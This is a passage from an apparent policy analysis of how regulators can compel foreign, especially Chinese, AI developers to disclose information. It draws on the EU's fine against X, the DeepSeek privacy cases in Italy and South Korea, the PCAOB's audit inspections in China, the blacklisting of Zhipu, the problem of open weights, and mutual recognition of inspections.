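If the Commission opens proceedings, it must tell the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct happens, or after it ends if it is continuing, regardless of when the Commission discovers it. A company that hid a single breach for five years could therefore escape a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission therefore has good reason to send early requests even to developers it has no immediate plan to investigate.

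### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million for breaching transparency rules in the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It was the first fine under that law. The Commission found that X's blue checkmark misled users about whether an account was verified, that its public database of advertisements was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

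The decision fined X and required it to correct the violations. X had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan for the advertisements and the data. If it missed those deadlines, the Commission could add periodic penalties. The same combination would suit an AI developer that withheld test results, because a company could pay a fine and still withhold the results.

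In February 2026, X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. An appeal does not automatically suspend payment, though the Commission normally accepts a bank guarantee instead while the case continues. The EU's judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and they can do the same with fines under the AI Act.

The case is the clearest example of the EU punishing a technology company for withholding information, but it was slow. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and took almost two years to reach a decision, not counting any appeal. At that pace, an AI Act case opened in December 2026 would produce a fine in late 2028. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra in about seven months, so the model at issue would probably be obsolete long before the ruling.

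X is also under a second investigation, which the Commission opened in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images made with Grok appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The first fine was less than two months old at the time, and the new case concerns different duties, so the investigation is not evidence that the fine failed to deter X.

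## Reaching a company in another country

X has a subsidiary in Dublin, so the Commission had somewhere to send its decision and a company to collect the fine from. DeepSeek had no office in the EU when its chatbot became popular there in January 2025, and it stored users' data in China. A regulator can fine such a company, but it can't send inspectors to Hangzhou, question the staff or easily collect the money. It has to use whatever the company needs from the regulator's country as leverage.

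### Points of contact

Some laws apply to any company with local users. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, covers any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Regulators can also warn users directly, as the data protection authorities of Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Lithuania did about DeepSeek in February 2025. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, consider such warnings legitimate but imperfect, since they help only people who see them and have an alternative.

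A legal representative gives the regulator someone local to deal with. Under the EU AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint one in writing before it puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why, which could give officials an early warning. But a representative may be a small firm that represents many clients, has no test records of its own and can't pay a large fine.

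The Act also excuses providers of open-weight models from appointing a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about a third of the compute at which the Act presumes such a risk, so the company would probably not need a representative for a model of that size.

The GDPR has its own rule on representatives, with no exception for open weights. On 21 May 2025 the Greek data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative, and a week later the company appointed a firm in Vienna. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators get faster results from duties when it is plain whether a company has met them. That seems right, although hiring a firm is also much cheaper than changing how a service handles data.

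App stores can cut a company off from new users, but they may choose not to. On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged them to review it but not to remove it, and both kept it. The legal argument was also open to doubt, and app stores are poorly placed to settle such a dispute. Christakis and Raj think that a company collecting data directly from users is not making a "transfer" as the commissioner alleged, though it may be breaking other parts of the GDPR.

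Cloud hosts and chipmakers could put pressure on a developer even if it has no foreign users. For example, a government could grant an export licence for chips only if the buyer agreed to inspections. Most of that leverage disappears once the chips arrive, unless the buyer expects to need more of them.

Access to capital gives a government similar leverage, but only while the government can still offer that access. American rules in force since January 2025 prohibit many investments in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the United States can no longer offer those companies American money in exchange for disclosure.

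Countries have more leverage when they act together. Suppose a foreign developer would have to spend $20 million to meet one regulator's demands, but expects to earn only $15 million in that country over the next few years. It will leave. If four such countries make the same demands and accept the same evidence, complying still costs $20 million, but leaving would mean giving up $60 million, so the developer has good reason to stay.

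### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Italy and South Korea both questioned DeepSeek about personal data in January 2025, with very different results.

| | Italy | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Garante, the data protection authority | Personal Information Protection Commission |
| Demand | 28 January: what data DeepSeek collects, from where, why and on what legal basis, and whether it stores them in China | Late January, by email: how data flow, on what legal basis, and whether any go abroad |
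| DeepSeek's reply | By 30 January: it does not operate in Italy, and EU law does not apply to it | 31 January: it had failed to take Korean law into account when it launched worldwide |
| Measure | 30 January: an immediate order to stop processing Italian users' data | 15 February: DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the regulator's advice |
| Result | Order still in force a year later | Downloads resumed on 28 April |

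The Italian authority's statement, Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), calls DeepSeek's reply "entirely unsatisfactory". The company had already removed its app from the Italian stores, but people who had installed it could still use it, and the website still worked. According to Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, the authority then wrote to an association of smaller internet providers about this. It had no legal power to make providers block the site, although Italian law provides that power against pirated football and illegal betting.

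South Korea's measure had the same gap. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* quotes the regulator as saying that existing users could still use DeepSeek, and warning them to avoid entering personal information. But during the ten-week suspension, DeepSeek let users keep their prompts out of training, wrote a privacy policy in Korean, added age checks and appointed a local representative.

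The Korean investigators had found that DeepSeek was sending the full text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it did this for security and to improve the service. The regulator thought it was unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped on 10 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that when downloads resumed, officials had not yet verified that the prompts already sent had been deleted. The regulator planned inspections at least twice a year, and an official quoted in the article intended to monitor compliance through the local representative.

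Christakis and Raj give three reasons for the difference. The Korean regulator had a reputation for tough enforcement, South Korea has stricter rules on local representatives, and the Korean market may have mattered more to DeepSeek. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* gives examples of the tough enforcement. The regulator fined the shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won in 2024, and later ordered the deletion of a model in a case about the payment company Kakao Pay. A developer might fear losing a model much more than a fine.

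Another Italian case suggests that the size of the demand mattered too. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users that its chatbot could make things up. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reports that the case ended in January 2026 with binding commitments. DeepSeek agreed to show permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and to invest in reducing such errors, according to the Italian Competition Authority (2026), which made no finding that the company had broken the law. DeepSeek, which had denied being subject to EU law in January 2025, thus negotiated with another Italian regulator within a year. By then it had a European representative, and the warning label cost little to add.

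DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees at the time, so some of its early conduct may have come from confusion rather than defiance. Its first reply to Italy still did a lot of damage, because a regulator can't negotiate changes with a company that denies operating in its country.

Because these were privacy cases, they are only partly useful as a model for a safety regulator. The Korean investigators could compare the privacy policy with what the app sent, and DeepSeek could fix most of the faults by changing the app or its documents. A safety regulator would need test records and training logs from Hangzhou, and China's data law might stop DeepSeek from handing them over even if it wanted to.

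### American inspections of Chinese auditors

American regulators faced the same obstacle with Chinese accounting firms for more than a decade. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect auditors, covers firms in more than 50 jurisdictions if they audit companies with shares on American exchanges. Chinese authorities would not let it fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly because they said audit files might contain state secrets.

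In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $310 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. Under the act, if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board determined for three years in a row that Chinese authorities were obstructing its inspections of auditors, shares in the companies those auditors served could no longer be traded in the United States.

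The PCAOB made its first such determination in 2021. According to PCAOB figures from that time, 15 audit firms had signed reports for 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion in total. In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials should lead any inspection on Chinese soil. On 26 August the two sides signed an agreement on access.

The PCAOB (2022) had set three conditions for calling its access complete:

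- It alone chose which firms and audits to inspect and which possible violations to investigate, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors could see complete audit files, with nothing removed, and keep what they needed.
- They could interview, and take testimony from, anyone involved in the audits.

It then tested each of them. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November, and inspected eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They chose the kinds of audit that China had previously kept from them, including those of large state-owned companies. They asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, to see whether the Chinese side would meet both deadlines. It did, and on 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its determinations. Congress kept up the pressure by cutting the three years to two that same month.

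In May 2023 the PCAOB announced that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Rappler (2023) reports that the auditors had failed to collect enough evidence to support the companies' accounts, and that the two firms held 40% of the market for such audits. The inspectors chose cases that looked risky, so the results don't show that seven in eight Chinese audits were bad, and the PCAOB often finds similar problems when it first inspects firms in other countries. Still, the inspections revealed real faults that the secrecy had hidden. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

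The PCAOB may have had less complete access than it thought. Two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which may have put some of the most sensitive files out of reach. In February 2026 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

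The agreement was still operating in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He was the first head of the PCAOB to visit the mainland, where he met the securities regulator and a deputy finance minister and watched inspectors at work in Shanghai. The visit came amid closer American scrutiny of the agreement, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China.

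### Why the audit threat worked

The 2020 law worked because it punished companies for something only their government could change, unfair as that sounds. Fining the auditors would have achieved little, because they could not hand over their files without official permission. But the threat of expelling 191 companies gave the Chinese government a reason to negotiate, after a decade of talks without such a threat had failed.

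Several other conditions helped, and few of them hold for Chinese AI developers.

| Condition in the audit case | Position for Chinese AI developers |
|---|---|
| The companies wanted access to American investors | True of Alibaba and Baidu, which have shares in New York; not of DeepSeek, which has no American listing, or Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong |
| The law set a definite penalty and a timetable | No American law ties market access to AI inspections |
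| Inspectors could define complete access and test it | Possible for test records and computer logs, but nobody has agreed on a list |
| The inspecting agency had staff and established methods | Evaluators are few, and their methods are new |
| The files described the business but were not its main asset | True of test records; not of model weights |

Alibaba is the best candidate for a similar rule, since it trains large models and would lose a valuable listing. But a law that covered only Alibaba would put little pressure on Beijing, which might rather see one company give up its New York listing than let foreigners examine its models. The Chinese government treats AI as a strategic technology, and it never saw accounting that way.

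The model weights are probably the hardest problem, so an AI version of the agreement would have to require less. It might let inspectors see any test records they choose and interview the staff who ran the tests, while the weights stay on the company's machines under managed access.

### The blacklisting of Zhipu

The United States has also sanctioned a Chinese developer that had joined a safety regime. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul pledge at the summit in May 2024, although the organisers had approached others. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and several subsidiaries on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on this list with goods or technology covered by export rules, and the department normally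 refuses one. The department said it listed Zhipu because the company's research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

The listing had nothing to do with the Seoul promises, and the department may have been right about the military link. But it came less than a month before Zhipu's safety framework was due, and other Chinese companies could see that the one firm among them to sign had gained no visible goodwill in Washington. They could also reasonably worry that a candid framework would be used as evidence for listing them too, because a company that reports its model could help with cyberattacks is also telling foreign trade officials that the model has military uses.

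There is little evidence that the listing changed anyone's behaviour. Zhipu missed the deadline, but so did Mistral in France and two other Chinese signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, which the January decision did not affect. Zhipu also kept cooperating with some foreigners, answering the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 when DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. It is plausible that the listing discouraged cooperation, but the record would look much the same if it had not.

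The listing limits what the United States can threaten Zhipu with next, because a company that has already lost its American suppliers has less reason to fear losing them for failing to file a safety report. Washington could restore some leverage by publishing what Zhipu would have to do to get off the list. It could also promise other companies not to base trade sanctions on anything they disclose to a safety regime, much as Congress did for reports of cyberattacks.

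### Open weights after a ban

A regulator that blocks a service cuts local users off from the company's servers, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without those servers. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and, at about one byte each, takes up roughly 671 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running it quickly takes expensive equipment, but DeepSeek also released smaller versions that run on a good laptop.

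Within two weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were both offering it on their cloud services. In February the American company Perplexity published a modified version trained to answer questions that China's government censors. DeepSeek's licence allows other companies to distribute and modify the model, and DeepSeek could not have stopped them after the release even if a court had ordered it to.

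These copies of R1 nearly solve the problem for a privacy regulator, because a German who uses one on a server in Frankfurt sends no data to China. But they are a problem for a safety regulator, since a model that helps with cyberattacks is just as dangerous on that server. The Italian order could therefore protect some Italians' data without limiting what the model can do.

Christakis and Raj cite a CAISI estimate that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1 appeared, while regulators were acting against the service. They also cite Microsoft's estimates that the chatbot has 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but very little in North America and Europe. They attribute part of the gap to regulation. But OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of those four countries, so the lack of competition there probably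 explains much of it.

Governments still have a few tools after a company releases a model's weights. They can ban the model from their own computers, as the US Department of Energy did in August 2025 with DeepSeek's models, including downloaded weights. They can ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove a file, which would slow down casual users. Searching for copies by their hashes would find only exact duplicates.

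Checks on open-weight models therefore have to happen before the weights are published. A developer could offer a new model only through its own servers for the first month or two while a testing body examined it, then publish the weights if the results were acceptable. That would give testers much longer than the few days they had with Moonshot's Kimi K3. The delay would be a burden on the developer, but a much smaller one than a ban on open weights.

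### What Chinese developers tell their own government

China's own regulators may have answers that a foreign regulator has trouble getting from a Chinese company. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials can also require it to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works, and they must keep what they learn confidential.

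This is the kind of confidential disclosure that Western regimes have been trying to arrange, and in some ways it goes further. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold most details of their training data from the public, and no American state law on frontier models requires them to give those details to officials. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of services that have completed the process (346 by March 2025), but not the evidence behind its decisions. Since November 2025, companies in China have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours, whereas California allows 15 days for most AI incidents.

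But the rules are mainly about content. The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement, and requires companies to maintain at least 2,000 test questions. A model passes if at least 90% of its sampled answers are acceptable. A developer could meet these requirements without finding out whether its model would help someone make a virus or would try to escape its controls. The rules also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they leave the same gap for internal use as the EU AI Act. Official guidance from September 2025 does discuss weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

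A Chinese developer may be fairly accountable to its own government for what its chatbot says about politics, but much less accountable for catastrophic risk. Foreigners can't judge either kind of accountability very well, because they see only the list of approved services.

Chinese developers have published very little on severe risks. When the Future of Life Institute graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in July 2026, none had a full safety framework. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote the main Chinese framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets warning levels and red lines for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models and reported that none had crossed a red line. A Chinese company that wanted a framework could therefore adapt one written in its own country.

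Singer points out that the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024, which DeepSeek signed, cover the security of data and open-source models in more detail than the Seoul pledge but don't share its focus on red lines. He suggests that the Chinese government didn't want to appear to restrict an industry it was trying to promote. The alliance behind the commitments earlier helped draft recommendations that became binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes, so the Chinese pledge may be more likely than the American pledges to become law.

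### Talks between governments and mutual recognition

If a Chinese company is not allowed to answer a foreign regulator, the two governments have to deal with each other, as China and the United States did over audits. Those two have made little progress on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement included any way to check what a developer does.

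Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, says the discussions have since stalled. The United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China "cannot accept" verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. The institute expects serious cooperation only after a crisis.

"Cannot" may be too strong. China refused for years to open its audit files, then opened them when its companies risked losing their US stock market listings. The objection also doesn't apply to every kind of verification, since an inspector who watches a test run in secure hardware never receives the weights. But the technology for making such a test convincing is still immature, and neither government has offered the other an incentive comparable to a stock market listing.

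Under mutual recognition, each government checks its own companies and the others accept the results, so no foreign inspectors are needed. The United States and the EU already do this for medicine factories. They spent several years assessing whether each other's inspectors were good enough, and since 2019 each has relied on the inspections the other carries out at home. Mutual recognition would appeal to a secretive Chinese developer because its records would never leave the country, so the laws on data exports would matter much less. A company from any country would also face one inspection instead of five.

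Relying on a company's home regulator can fail, as it did in aviation. Regulators around the world had relied heavily on American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed within five months. In March 2019 China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, and European officials insisted on their own review before they let it fly again. A government has a reason to be lenient with a national champion, and the American and Chinese governments both see their AI developers roughly that way.

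The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea could try mutual recognition among themselves first, because they trust one another more and a joint standard would give them more leverage over developers elsewhere. Mutual recognition between the United States and China would have to start with narrow facts. A certificate might state that a company ran an agreed test on a particular model before release, or that its training compute stayed below a threshold. It should not state that the model is safe, because the two governments don't agree on what that means.

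If a model has open weights, a foreign institute can check its certificate without anyone's permission by downloading the model and repeating the test. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores this way. China could not do the same with the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic, so an exchange on these terms would expose Chinese companies more than American ones. The United States would probably have to offer something extra, such as letting a neutral laboratory repeat the test on an American company's servers.
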